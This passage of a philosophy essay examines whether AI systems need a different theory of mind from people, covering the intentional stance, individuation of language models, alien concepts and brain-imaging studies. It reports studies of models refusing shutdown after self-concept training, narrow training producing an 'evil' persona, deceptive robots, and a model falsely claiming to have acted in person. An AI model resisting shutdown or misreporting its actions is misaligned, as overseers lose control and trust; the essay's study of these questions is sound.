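Attributing beliefs to a network can also explain its mistakes. Researchers trained a network to tell wolves from huskies, then used a technique called LIME to find out which parts of a picture decided its answer. They found that the network relied on snow, because most of the wolves in the training pictures stood in snow and most of the huskies did not. Someone who attributes to the network the belief that snow indicates a wolf can predict that it will mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

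The example supports Zerilli, but it also shows that Dennett's method can be insufficient on its own. Dennett tells the predictor to attribute the beliefs that the system ought to have, and a system that distinguishes wolves from huskies ought to have beliefs about the animals. Researchers had to discover the belief about snow by examining the network's behaviour. Once they had identified it, they could use it to predict the network as they would use a person's belief to predict that person.

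A more serious difficulty is that some of these beliefs may not carry over from one decision to another. Zerilli notes that an explanation of one decision can attribute a belief that contradicts others the network appears to have. If an observer needed a new belief for every decision, the attributions would be as empty as those in Dennett's lectern example. The degree view therefore applies only to networks whose behaviour follows from a manageable number of stable beliefs. The risk tool meets this condition, but not every network will.

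Zerilli allows for several cases in which people need to know more about how a system works:

- A belief-desire explanation may not yield reliable predictions. If a great many features contribute equally to a decision, a short list leaves out too much and a full list is too long to be useful.
- People may know the system's reason without being able to tell whether it is a good one. A medical system might associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia. In that case there is a likely explanation, which is that doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, but other correlations have no known explanation.
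- Engineers need a deeper account to repair a system that malfunctions, or to improve one that works.

Explaining a person's behavior can also require more than knowing their intentions, for some of the same reasons as with machines. A doctor attributes slurred speech after a stroke to brain damage, not to what the patient wanted to say.

Zerilli's argument covers only systems that learn from labelled examples. He assumes these systems are too unsophisticated to deceive anyone, so his argument doesn't apply to a robot that can mislead its user. He also asks whether people can judge a decision, which is easier than predicting every decision a system will make.

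### Whether the predictor has to assume rationality

In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez (2020) objects to using the intentional stance on robots, partly because of deception. He also draws on Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich's argument that people can read minds without assuming rationality. If Jones does something he knows is bad for him, observers explain that he wanted to do it, although the desire is not rational. If he misjudges a probability because of a common bias, they say he has a poor grasp of probability, and someone who knows the bias can predict the mistake. Dennett's intentional stance, which assumes rationality, seems unable to account for either case.

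Páez rejects the possible reply that robots are different because engineers design them to be rational. This would be true, Páez argues, only if engineers built robots from logical rules and for "saintly purposes". Current robots combine several deep-learning systems. These systems can depart from any reasonable standard of rationality, and they inherit the biases of the people who train them. Researchers have also built robots that can deceive.

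Parts of the objection depend on what "rational" means. In the formal model from the previous section, an agent is rational to the extent that its choices serve its desires, whatever those are. By this definition, Jones counts as rational if he wants the harmful thing enough, and a liar does if lying serves his desires. Páez thinks any account of rationality with an ethical component would also require honesty.

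Biases are harder to accommodate because they are systematic, and β covers only random mistakes. Lowering the estimate of an agent's rationality is not enough to predict its next mistake; the predictor has to know the particular bias.

This problem arises for people as much as for networks. If knowledge of biases helps people predict one another, then the theory of human mind already contains more than an assumption of rationality. In that case, Páez has shown that the intentional stance describes that theory incompletely, but not that machines need a different theory.

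An example from Apperly and colleagues shows that a practical difference remains. Suppose that Maxi prefers chocolate to fruit, fruit to cake, and cake to chocolate. At least one of these preferences must be a mistake, but rationality alone doesn't determine which. People usually decide as others around them would, and Maxi, who grew up among the same people, may well agree. An observer of the wolf network has no such custom and has to run tests. Testing takes longer, but this is a difference of degree as long as the tests reveal biases that a theory like the human one can express.

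Páez himself, however, thinks that adapting any general theory of human mindreading to robots is a mistake, and that researchers should instead study particular robots built for particular purposes and users. This advice is compatible with a difference in degree, since a separate theory for each kind of robot could use the same variables with different values.

### Distance and observation

The robot whose sensor works through screens can show the trade-off between distance and observation. After a hidden move from box A to box B, it opens B about 98% of the time, while a robot with ordinary sight opens B about 2% of the time. Each time the observer sees a robot open B after such a move, the odds that it can sense through screens increase by a factor of about 55.

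Suppose the observer starts by thinking that one robot in 20 has such a sensor. After seeing the robot open B once, she should be about 74% sure that it has the sensor, and after the second time more than 99% sure. If she starts by thinking that only one robot in 1,000 has the sensor, she should be about 5% sure after the first time, 75% after the second and more than 99% after the third. She therefore needs one more observation to become about as sure when she starts by thinking the sensor is 50 times as rare.

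The third step of the argument needs correcting, because distance in this calculation means how unlikely the observer thought the true values were, not how unlike a person the machine is. A thermostat is far less like a person than a chatbot is, but almost anyone can predict it, because it does very little and everyone knows what it is for. Error grows with both the agent's unfamiliarity and its complexity.

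The calculation also shows when observation fails. An observer who gives the sensor a probability of zero will still give it zero after a thousand trials, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. Observation also won't help her if her theory cannot represent the sensor. A predictor who learns nothing from repeated surprises therefore has some reason to suspect that a variable is missing. ToMnet had this kind of difficulty with erratic agents.

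The observer can also learn this quickly only if the robot stays the same. People usually change gradually, but a robot's maker might update its software every week, and the observer's old evidence may then no longer apply.

### Measurement and chaos

More observation or effort would reduce the difficulties described so far. A limit in principle would remain despite any amount of observation, effort or computation. If machines had such a limit and people did not, the argument from degree would fail, even though machines had the same variables as people.

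Pinball has something close to a fixed limit on prediction. AI Impacts, a research group, has calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of roughly 244 million (5^12), which turns an error the width of an atom into one as wide as a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than an atom's width, so nobody can predict its path beyond about 12 bounces, however good their theory of pinball is.

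Digital computers are largely free of this problem because engineers design the circuits to push every signal back to a clear 0 or 1, so small disturbances die out instead of growing. Someone who has a program, its inputs and any random numbers it uses can run it again and get the same result, if the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order. Nobody can do that with a person. A robot's behavior on a busy street still depends on unpredictable surroundings, but so does a pedestrian's. If chaos limits prediction, it does so at least as much for people as for machines.

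Rerunning a program is not mindreading, though. As Zerilli notes, someone could simulate an agent and predict it with high confidence without coming any closer to understanding why it acted as it did.

### Opponents who play better than the predictor

Another candidate is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An author cannot work out what a character much cleverer than himself would think of. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he planned to write about a human hero whose intelligence is amplified. When he later tried something similar, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it in a letter, reproduced in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

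The Arbital wiki page *Vingean uncertainty* makes an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. If someone could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Someone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict all of its moves. She can still predict that it will win, as Dennett said of chess programs in general.

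Suppose a chess player facing Deep Blue writes down how likely she thinks each of its possible moves is, and another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. Her predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A move she thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move is probably strong for a reason she missed, and she should expect to lose sooner. Her beliefs about where the game is heading come from knowing that Deep Blue chooses moves in order to win, and her list of probabilities for the next move doesn't include that.

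The argument shows only that a weaker player cannot predict every move. She might predict nine out of ten and lose because of the tenth. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds two conditions. The domain has to be too complicated for perfect play, which excludes noughts and crosses, where an adult can know the best move in every position. The predictor also has to work without the help of a machine. A reader commented on the page that a person could, with enough time, carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. This would take far too long to be useful, but it means that the obstacle is a shortage of computation rather than a limit in principle.

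The weaker player doesn't need new variables to predict Deep Blue's moves either. She knows its goal and can see the board. She doesn't know the value of each move, which can take an enormous search to estimate, so a faster computer would help her where a different theory of mind would not.

People are unpredictable to one another in the same way. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* gives both the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and the engine Stockfish as examples of opponents whose moves an ordinary player cannot predict. The predictor doesn't have to be less intelligent. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a passenger who doesn't know the city cannot predict which way a friend will turn at each junction, but she is confident that they will reach the airport.

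How much this matters depends on the domain. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. Machines that outperform people in more domains will surprise them in more domains. The available help also differs. A novice who cannot follow Carlsen can ask another grandmaster, but no human player is as good as the best engines, so anyone who wants to check an engine's moves needs another machine.

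Predicting what a capable system will achieve requires knowing its goal. Deep Blue's programmers could be confident that it would try to win because they had written it to search for winning positions. If observers are wrong about the goal, the system's competence makes their forecast worse. Arbital suggests that an observer who doesn't know the goal could still infer some things about the system. For example, someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that it moved electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. People with unknown aims pose the same problem, but an observer can usually make a better first guess about what a person wants.

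### Programs that no general method can predict

Undecidability is a limit that no amount of computation removes. The best-known example, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, concerns whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a method, H, gave the right answer for every program and input. Someone could then write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If it would, D runs for ever; otherwise, D stops.

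When D is given its own text, it runs for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong either way, so no such method exists. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs. For example, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print a particular sentence.

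The undecidability of the halting problem rules out only a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Many individual programs are easy to settle, and anyone can find out what a program will do in its next million steps by running it for a million steps. Real computers also have limited memory. One with n bits has at most 2^n possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^n steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will keep repeating. Whether it will stop is therefore answerable in principle, but rarely in practice, because even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

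The theorem applies to people to the extent that they can follow a program. Suppose Alice decides to work through D's instructions with pencil and paper until she reaches the end. Predicting whether she will ever finish is the same problem as predicting whether D will stop. In reality she will get tired or run out of paper, just as a computer runs out of memory. Undecidability therefore gives no reason to think machines need a different kind of theory from people.

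### Agents that know the prediction

An agent can also make itself unpredictable by using predictions of its behavior. For example, a robot could learn which box an observer expects it to open and then open the other one. Whatever she predicted would be wrong, even though the robot is simple and she may know exactly how it works.

Giving probabilities doesn't solve her problem. Suppose she announces a probability that the robot will open A, and the robot opens A if that number is below 0.5 and B otherwise. She never gives what happens a probability above 0.5, so under the scoring rule from the previous section she can't score better than 0.69 nats, the score for guessing, however much she observes or computes.

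However, the observer's prediction is bound to fail only if the robot reacts to her announcement and its response switches abruptly. If she keeps her prediction to herself and the robot cannot work it out, she can get it right. A second observer who hears the announcement and says nothing can predict the robot perfectly. Even a public prediction can come true if the robot reacts gradually. Suppose it opens A with a probability of 0.9 minus 0.6 times the probability she announces. An announcement of 0.5625 is then correct, because 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625. Whenever the response changes smoothly with the announcement, at least one announcement will be correct.

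People also change their behavior in response to predictions about it. A child whose brother says she always picks chocolate ice cream may choose vanilla to prove him wrong. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, where each player gains by outguessing the other, the best strategy for both is to choose at random, and neither can then predict the other better than chance.

Machines may have an advantage in evading prediction when the predictor is also a machine. A robot with the code of a program built to predict it could run the program, see the prediction, and do something else. If the predictor is a person, the robot has to guess the prediction from what it knows about that person, as the child does with her brother.

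## The argument that machines need a different kind of theory

None of these obstacles gives a predictor a reason to change the variables in her theory. Three independent arguments are meant to provide one, based on how she predicts, what she attributes beliefs to, and the contents of those beliefs.

### Simulation and unlike minds

Simulation depends on the two minds being similar. A woman can predict what a stranger will do when a dog growls at him by imagining the growl and noticing that she would back away, but this works only if his mind processes the growl much as hers does. If a machine's processes are unlike hers, imagining what she would do gives her no evidence of how it will behave.

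Someone who can't understand a machine by simulating it with her own mind can instead use theory, reasoning from general knowledge of how the machine works. Switching to theory need not change which variables she uses. But if she has only ever used simulation, she has no list of variables, because her own mind served in place of one. She has to build a theory of the machine from nothing, and it may or may not include beliefs and desires. The failure of simulation therefore shows that she has something to learn, but it takes a further argument to show that what she learns will differ in kind from the theory that, according to theory-theorists, people use to understand each other.

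How similar she must be to whatever she simulates also depends on what she wants to predict. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, discusses people with aphantasia, who lack mental imagery. They do well on mental rotation tasks, answering more slowly but more accurately than other people. Someone who simulates them by rotating a mental image of her own will usually predict their answers correctly but not their speed. Shevlin uses the case to distinguish "deep" mental concepts, such as imagery or nausea, which imply a particular mechanism, from "shallow" ones, such as belief and desire, which mostly don't. If he is right, a machine's differences from us matter much less for predicting what it will do about a parcel than for predicting how it would react to spoiled food.

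Language models may also resemble people in ways that matter, because they learned from human text. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, describe two human errors with parallels in the models. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" often report having seen "sleep", which was not on it, and language models likewise state plausible associations as facts. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people tend to answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Early or small models often gave the same answer, which someone could have predicted after noticing her own impulse to say "two".

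The resemblance is patchy, though. In 2024, language models had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". A person imagining this task pictures ten letters in a row, but the model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception, so someone predicting the model's behavior can allow for it, as they would for a robot that cannot see through glass.

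A harder case is an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its language model Claude run a vending-machine business in its offices. Shevlin recounts that Claude claimed to have visited an address in person and announced that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone who predicted its behavior by simulating a shopkeeper with that intention would have expected a person to deliver the goods. Training on human text is a good reason to expect human-sounding sentences, but a weaker reason to expect those sentences to be connected to the speaker's abilities and actions as a person's usually are.

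### A model that advised its own copy

If simulation fails because the simulator is unlike its target, a language model should be able to predict a copy of itself very well. In *Silico-centric Theory of Mind*, Mukherjee and Chang (2024) tested something close to this with GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced. They chose the Strange Stories, a test the model could already pass, in which the reader explains why characters act as they do. In one story, a boy tells his aunt that he likes a hat he finds ugly.

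Each of the 250 trials used nine instances of the model. One instance read the test and decided whether another language model would benefit from instructions on how to approach it. The researchers gave a second instance the same task but told it that the test-taker was identical to it. Both could return an empty reply if they judged instructions unnecessary. A third instance judged whether the instructions were useful. Three more took the test, one without help and two with the instructions, and the last three scored the answers.

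Both advisers wrote long instructions every time, averaging 2,918 characters for the unspecified model and 3,049 for the copy. The instructions consisted of advice such as paying attention to context and remembering that characters may have false beliefs. The judge called them useful in all 250 trials, but they made practically no difference to the test-takers' scores, which averaged 1.962 out of 2 without help, and 1.966 and 1.963 with it.

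Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the model failed to understand its own kind. It could have attempted the stories, found that it could answer them, and worked out from this what its copy needed, but it treated the copy as less capable than itself. If they are right, a predictor that resembles its target must also use that resemblance to simulate it.

A habit of compliance would explain the results at least as well. The prompt asked whether the test-taker "would benefit" from instructions, listed what they might include, and invited the model to write them if they "may be useful". A system trained to be helpful will tend to accept such an invitation. The judge's verdicts are weak evidence against this explanation, since the judge had no text to write and could have chosen "Not Useful", but its prompt contained the same list of useful-sounding strategies. It is also unclear whether the advice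 was foolish. The advisers had seen the test but not the scores, and many people would offer a capable colleague a few tips before an exam.

The comparison between the two advisers is inconclusive. The instructions for the copy were about 4% longer, although knowing that the test-taker was a copy should have made them shorter or unnecessary. But the prompts also differed in wording, since one used the phrase "additional instructions" and the other only "instructions". A better check would include some test-takers that plainly need help and some that plainly don't. If the model wrote 3,000 characters for all of them, its advice would be evidence of its habits but not of its theory of other models. The experiment is best read as a historical result about GPT-4-Turbo and one way of wording the prompt.

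### What has the beliefs

The human theory assumes one lasting subject per body. It predicts an action from the beliefs and desires of whoever acts, and with people it is obvious who that is. But a company runs the same language model for many users at once. Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that she has moved the chocolate to the blue cupboard, and Ben, in a separate conversation with the same chatbot, asks where the chocolate is. An observer who treats the chatbot as one subject will predict that it sends Ben to the blue cupboard, but it won't unless the system shares memories between accounts.

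Philosophers have proposed several bearers for a language model's beliefs:

- the model itself, meaning its parameters, which are the same for every user;
- the hardware that runs it at a given time;
- the instance, meaning the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever hardware does the work;
- the thread, meaning the conversation as it continues, even if the company switches models partway;
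- the persona, or character, that the model plays.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the case for several possible subjects of machine mental states, including the model, the hardware and the conversation thread. Chalmers rejects the model partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. Hardware is also a poor candidate because a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single server handles many conversations in parallel. Chalmers favours the thread. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he says users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which are bound to the memory of a conversation.

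The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. A language model produces its reply one token at a time, and Birch thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the parameters connect one step to the next, which is too little to make a persisting subject. Beckmann and Butlin answer that much more information passes between the steps. The model stores intermediate results as it processes each token, and later steps retrieve the relevant ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction that follows a hundred earlier tokens draws on 64,000 such connections (8 × 80 × 100), each carrying 128 numbers. They conclude that the instance is a better candidate for a persisting subject than the thread, because a different model that took over the conversation would not inherit these results.

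This matters less to someone who only wants to predict the model. An observer with the transcript and the parameters would lose nothing if the provider deleted the stored results, because the same model can recompute them from the transcript.

Prediction suggests a different difficulty: the properties an observer uses to predict a machine's behavior don't all belong to the same thing. If a provider hands a conversation to another model halfway through, the observer should expect the new model to use what the user said earlier, because it receives the transcript, but not to make the same mistakes as the old one. What the user said belongs to the conversation, general knowledge and error rates belong to the model's parameters, and manner and apparent goals may belong to the persona. In people, all of these stay together, so a theory of human mind doesn't need to separate them.

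### Role play and personas

In 2023, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. Users could apply ordinary ideas of belief and desire to the character, as they do with a character in a play, without supposing that the system behind it has a human mind. Shevlin objects that role play normally requires a player. An actor's character sounds distressed because the actor really intends to portray distress. Shevlin notes that Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If nothing in a language model has intentions, something else has to explain why the character is predictable.

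One explanation is that the model stitches together patterns from human writing. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result makes sense even though nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison suits models that have had only their initial training on text, which drift between voices, better than current assistants, which keep a steady character while they search the web and use other tools.

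Beckmann and Butlin report evidence that personas have a basis inside the models. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to profiles of behaviour. They have also found that further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, can push a model into a broadly "evil" persona that appears in unrelated conversations. The theory of human mind predicts part of this. Clients who kept receiving insecure code from a programmer would suspect his character and expect trouble elsewhere. But they would not expect a course in writing insecure code to make an honest programmer malicious, and something like that happens to the models.

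Small changes in wording can also make a model fail. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems could still fail on variants of the question whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. They treat instability across prompts as a challenge to the claim that the models have stable beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues are more cautious about drawing conclusions from such failures, because a system can have an ability that particular conditions prevent it from showing. People often judge a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts, and nobody infers that they cannot reason about conjunctions. This is a fair defence of the models' abilities, but it doesn't help anyone predict which wordings will cause failures.

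Examining a model's internal activity cannot yet settle the matter either. Millière and Buckner describe an attempt to use that activity to detect what a model represents as true. The detectors did worse than chance on negated versions of the sentences they were trained on, so they had probably picked up something that merely tends to accompany true sentences.

### What a model calls "I"

A recent experiment shows that how a model answers the question of individuation can affect what it chooses. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on statements about what "I" refers to. Depending on the version, "I" was the model's parameters, its running instance, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. Each version used 1,200 short dialogues that expressed no wishes and made no value judgements. The researchers then described a maintainer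 who proposed to end or replace one of these things, and asked the model whether it approved. They also asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the model itself.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Change in refusals to end it (percentage points) | Replies that call an identical copy "me" |
|---|---|---|
| Its parameters | +45 | 70% |
| Its running instance | +52 | 0% |
| Its model family | +27 | 39% |
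| Its goal | +8 | 80% |
| Its preferences | +24 | 83% |

Before this training, the models referred to the copy as themselves in fewer than 1% of replies. The training didn't make them protective in general, since their refusals to end the other things fell more often than they rose. The models that identified with their parameters agreed to a shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would replace them, but only 18% if an unrelated model would.

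An observer who knew nothing about these self-descriptions would have predicted the choices badly. But the human theory can account for most of the pattern. Someone who wants to continue existing and believes she is her parameters will object to losing every copy of them but mind much less about losing one. The researchers installed a belief with one set of questions, and it carried over to quite different ones, as it must if the difference is one of degree. The small effect for goals fits less well, and choices in written scenarios may not match what a model would do if it really controlled its servers.

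The best reply to the argument from individuation is that the observer can treat each conversation, or each persona within a conversation, as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. She already does this with people. The parameters that all instances share are then like a common upbringing, though a much more uniform one, so knowledge of one instance gives her strong expectations about the next. ToMnet similarly separated what it had learned about agents in general from what it learned about a particular agent.

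This reply works as long as the persona lasts. Beckmann and Butlin warn that some prompts radically change a model's behaviour partway through a conversation. An observer who posits a new agent after every surprise gains no predictive power, as in Dennett's lectern example. She needs a rule that tells her beforehand which inputs will produce which persona. People also change with their company, but an actor playing Macbeth keeps his ordinary beliefs, such as where he lives. If a prompt can replace nearly all of a system's apparent beliefs and goals at once, the rule linking prompts to personas is an addition to the human theory, and the argument succeeds for that system.

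### Contents that human concepts do not express

A predictor who attributes a belief has to say what the belief is about, and she can only use concepts she has. If a machine's states have contents that no human concept expresses, she cannot state what it believes, however well she has identified the believer. Cappelen and Dever (2025) explore this possibility in a chapter of *Going Whole Hog* they label speculative. But they argue for most of the book that ChatGPT has a mind with much the same beliefs, desires and intentions as a human one.

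They imagine a town where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and finds a crucial factor. It identifies some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of that factor. The factor might be an unknown disease, which people would only need to name. But it might cut across categories such as disease and violence, so that people would struggle even to say what sort of thing they were looking for.

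The system in this example still sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't, as human predicates do, and people might learn the category from examples. In Cappelen and Dever's other example, a map-making system may redesign its own methods until its maps mix spatial, temporal and political relations, use an unfamiliar geometry, and contain symbols that mean something only in combination. Such a map might have no part that corresponds to a subject or a predicate. By the criterion used here, the town's unknown factor is a new value for an existing variable, provided that people can learn it. The map would require a different sort of variable, because no sentence would complete "the system believes that..."

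The evidence that current models have such contents is thin. Cappelen and Dever cite a 2023 study that used GPT-4 to describe what activates individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. One neuron responded to expressions of certainty, such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but also to "police". Another seemed related to truth, skin or sun. Most of the descriptions captured little of what the neurons did. An odd mixture might indicate an alien concept, or it might come from examining the wrong unit. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, researchers now look for meaningful features in directions that can involve many neurons, so one neuron may contribute to several ordinary features. Cappelen and Dever themselves say the results don't straightforwardly show alien content.

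A follower of the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson might reply that the worry describes something impossible. On their approach, an interpreter translates an unknown language by finding the meanings that make its speakers' behaviour most reasonable, and perhaps this always yields some translation. Cappelen and Dever answer that an interpreter could recognise that a system was sorting things intelligently, yet find that none of her own categories sorted them the same way. The method also assumes that the speaker has beliefs and desires, or acts rationally, which may not be true of some machines.

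They propose two remedies, bridging and integration. Bridging means finding a human content that corresponds to the alien one well enough to be useful. Sometimes it is enough for the two contents to be similar, as when two people associate slightly different ideas with a name and still understand each other. Sometimes one content is part of the other, as when a description of a painting captures some of what it shows. If neither relation holds, the interpreter can ask what function the alien content serves and look for a content of her own that serves the same function. "Ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, but a listener who hears it as "I am in pain" will usually respond correctly.

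A human category's usefulness as a stand-in for a machine's category depends on how closely the two match. If they agree in 95 cases out of 100, a predictor who uses the human category will be right about 95 times in 100, which is better than she often does with people. But she cannot see what the five exceptions have in common, so she can memorise them but not anticipate the next one. Cappelen and Dever connect this to safety through Isaac Asimov's fictional law that no robot may injure a human being. Designers could give a system exactly that rule only if it shared the human concept of injury.

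Integration goes further and has people acquire the alien concept. They could introduce a word, say "gloobish", for whatever the system is detecting when its red light flashes. If the word just means "makes the red light flash", it is easy to introduce but of little use, since learning it doesn't help anyone predict when the light will flash. People need a word that means the property itself. They often acquire such words by deferring to experts, as most people do with the names of diseases. Cappelen and Dever doubt that this will always work with a machine, because deference may require an expert who knows things, and because the customs that give human words their meaning may not extend to machines.

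Cappelen and Dever mention that physicists before relativity may have had no way to express fully what later physicists mean by "mass". Students now learn the later concept through years of examples and calculations. So some people can hold beliefs that others lack the concepts to describe, and the gap can close. Alien content would make a lasting difference in kind only if no amount of such training could give people the machine's concept. Nobody has yet shown this for any existing system.

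### Human mindreading as many methods

All three arguments compare machines with a single human theory of mind, but some philosophers think there isn't one. Páez draws on the work of Shannon Spaulding, who holds that how people understand one another depends on what they want to know, the situation, and stereotypes and social biases. If she is right, it is a mistake to ask whether a theory of machine mind differs from *the* theory of human mind, because a single comparison can't cover the different ways people understand one another.

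Some of the ways people predict one another may need more change than others when applied to a machine such as an airline's chatbot. A passenger can predict from the chatbot's role that it will ask for her booking number, just as she would with a clerk. She can predict from its beliefs that it will offer another flight once she has told it that hers is cancelled, but she has to remember that another conversation may not contain what she said. If she predicts from its character that it will be as patient today as it was yesterday, she may be wrong because the company has changed its instructions overnight. Predictions from character may therefore need a variable for instructions that she cannot see.

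Under pluralism, the distinction between degree and kind is still useful, but only if we first name the method of prediction. Otherwise the answer is always "degree", because people also predict one another from plain records of past behaviour, and a record can include anything. Someone who had watched the parcel agent for a week could predict its choices from the wording of each request, without any view about its mind. The claim that the agent differs in kind is about predicting it from beliefs and desires.

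Pluralism can also make research findings harder to generalize. If researchers study only particular robots, as Páez recommends, results from a hospital companion might not apply to a delivery robot at all. A general theory would be useful if it could predict how people should treat a machine that nobody has studied yet. Because new models arrive every few months, people are usually dealing with such machines.

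## Whether people already use a separate model for machines

People already bring assumptions to their dealings with robots and chatbots. They might use their theory of other people with a few values changed, or a second theory they have formed for machines. Which one they use is a separate question from which theory such machines need and how well people predict what the machines will do.

Psychologists have looked for signs of a separate model in people's brain activity, in how they explain what machines do, and in how much they follow a machine's advice.

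### A game against a computer, two robots and a man

When people think about what someone else believes or wants, two areas of the brain usually become more active: the right temporo-parietal junction, above and behind the ear, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. If people interpret machines the way they interpret one another, dealing with machines should also make these areas more active.

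In *Can Machines Think?* (2008), Krach, Hegel and colleagues tested this by scanning the brains of 20 young men while they played a game against four partners. The partners were a computer; a pair of Lego arms that pressed keys; BARTHOC Jr., a robot that looks like a five-year-old child and turned its head towards whoever was playing; and a man from the research team. Before the scan, each participant sat across a table from all four and practised.

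In every round, both players chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each won 20 points. If only one defected, he won 20 and the other won 10. If both defected, neither won anything. The researchers describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, but with these numbers a player never loses points by cooperating. The choice was hard because the researchers had told participants both to collect a high score and to beat their partner, and a player can only get ahead by defecting.

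Each man played 90 rounds against each partner. All the partners' moves were random, though none of the men noticed, so no partner played better than another. Differences in brain activity therefore came from what the men saw and believed about their partners.

Activity in both areas was lowest against the computer, higher against the Lego arms, higher still against BARTHOC Jr., and highest against the man. Even against the computer, the right temporo-parietal region was more active than in a control task where the men pressed the two buttons alternately. The active patch there covered 664 voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) for the computer, 1,123 for the Lego arms, 1,206 for BARTHOC Jr. and 2,602 for the man.

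A gradual rise suggests that people do the same thing with machines as with one another, only less of it. If the areas had responded only to the man, that would have suggested that people use a different method for machines. In the medial prefrontal area, the results depended on the statistical threshold. At a strict threshold, only BARTHOC Jr. and the man produced activity there, but at a lower one the computer and the Lego arms did too.

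The evidence for a steady rise is weaker than it sounds. Krach and colleagues decided beforehand how human-like each partner was, numbered them from 1 to 4, and tested whether activity rose in a straight line with the numbers. If activity had been equal for all three machines and higher only for the man, a straight line would still have accounted for 60% of the variation between the four partners. The researchers also tested for curves and found none that were significant, but 20 participants are too few to rule out a jump between the machines and the man. The voxel counts, which are only a rough guide, were almost equal for the two robots and far higher for the man.

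The men also said they had more fun the more human their partner was, so some of the extra activity may reflect interest in the game. But they defected about 60% of the time against every partner and took equally long to decide.

### Later brain studies

*Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* (Wykowska, 2020) describes a brain-imaging study with an all-or-none result. The study, apparently the one that Thierry Chaminade and colleagues published in 2012, compared a human partner with a robot and a computer program, and only the human partner activated the areas associated with mindreading. This seems to contradict the gradual rise, but the two studies' data may conflict less than their conclusions, because the medial prefrontal results from the earlier game show that a strict threshold can make weak activity look like none.

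They may also differ because participants believed different things about the robots. Wykowska reports experiments in which people saw a face on a screen look to one side. Their attention followed its gaze more strongly if they believed a person was controlling the eyes than if they believed a program was. This belief mattered more than whether the face was a human's or a robot's. Two people who have heard different things about the same robot might therefore treat it differently.

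Chatbots let researchers vary only whether people believe they are talking to a human or a machine. Metzgar's *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI* presents unpublished work in which 23 people lay in a scanner and had 40 spoken conversations with partners labelled as human or as AI. Every partner was the same AI system with the same instructions. People said more to the partners they thought were human, felt more connected to them, and rated the conversations more highly. But they used somewhat more phrases about mental states when they thought they were talking to an AI, the opposite of what one would expect if people stop thinking about minds when they talk to machines. Nine of the twelve language measures showed no difference, so one or two of the differences in the other three could be due to chance.

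Metzgar also mentions a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues, in which the brain's mindreading network responded differently to text from a chatbot than to text from a person. The participants could not tell which was which, so they can't have been applying one theory to machines and another to people. Something in the text must have caused the different responses. The same could be true of other studies in which the human and the machine behaved differently.

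What people say about machines' minds may also have little to do with this network. For *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* (2021), Hortensius, Kent and colleagues scanned 108 people while they watched a short animated film about a cloud and a stork. The participants also filled in a questionnaire about how far animals, devices and natural things such as mountains have minds, feelings and free will. Those who scored higher showed no consistent difference in the network's activity. In a second experiment, with 311 people, those who saw more of a mind in the film's characters were better at understanding and predicting them, but a general tendency to see minds in nonhuman things made no difference. Neither experiment tested how people respond to a machine.

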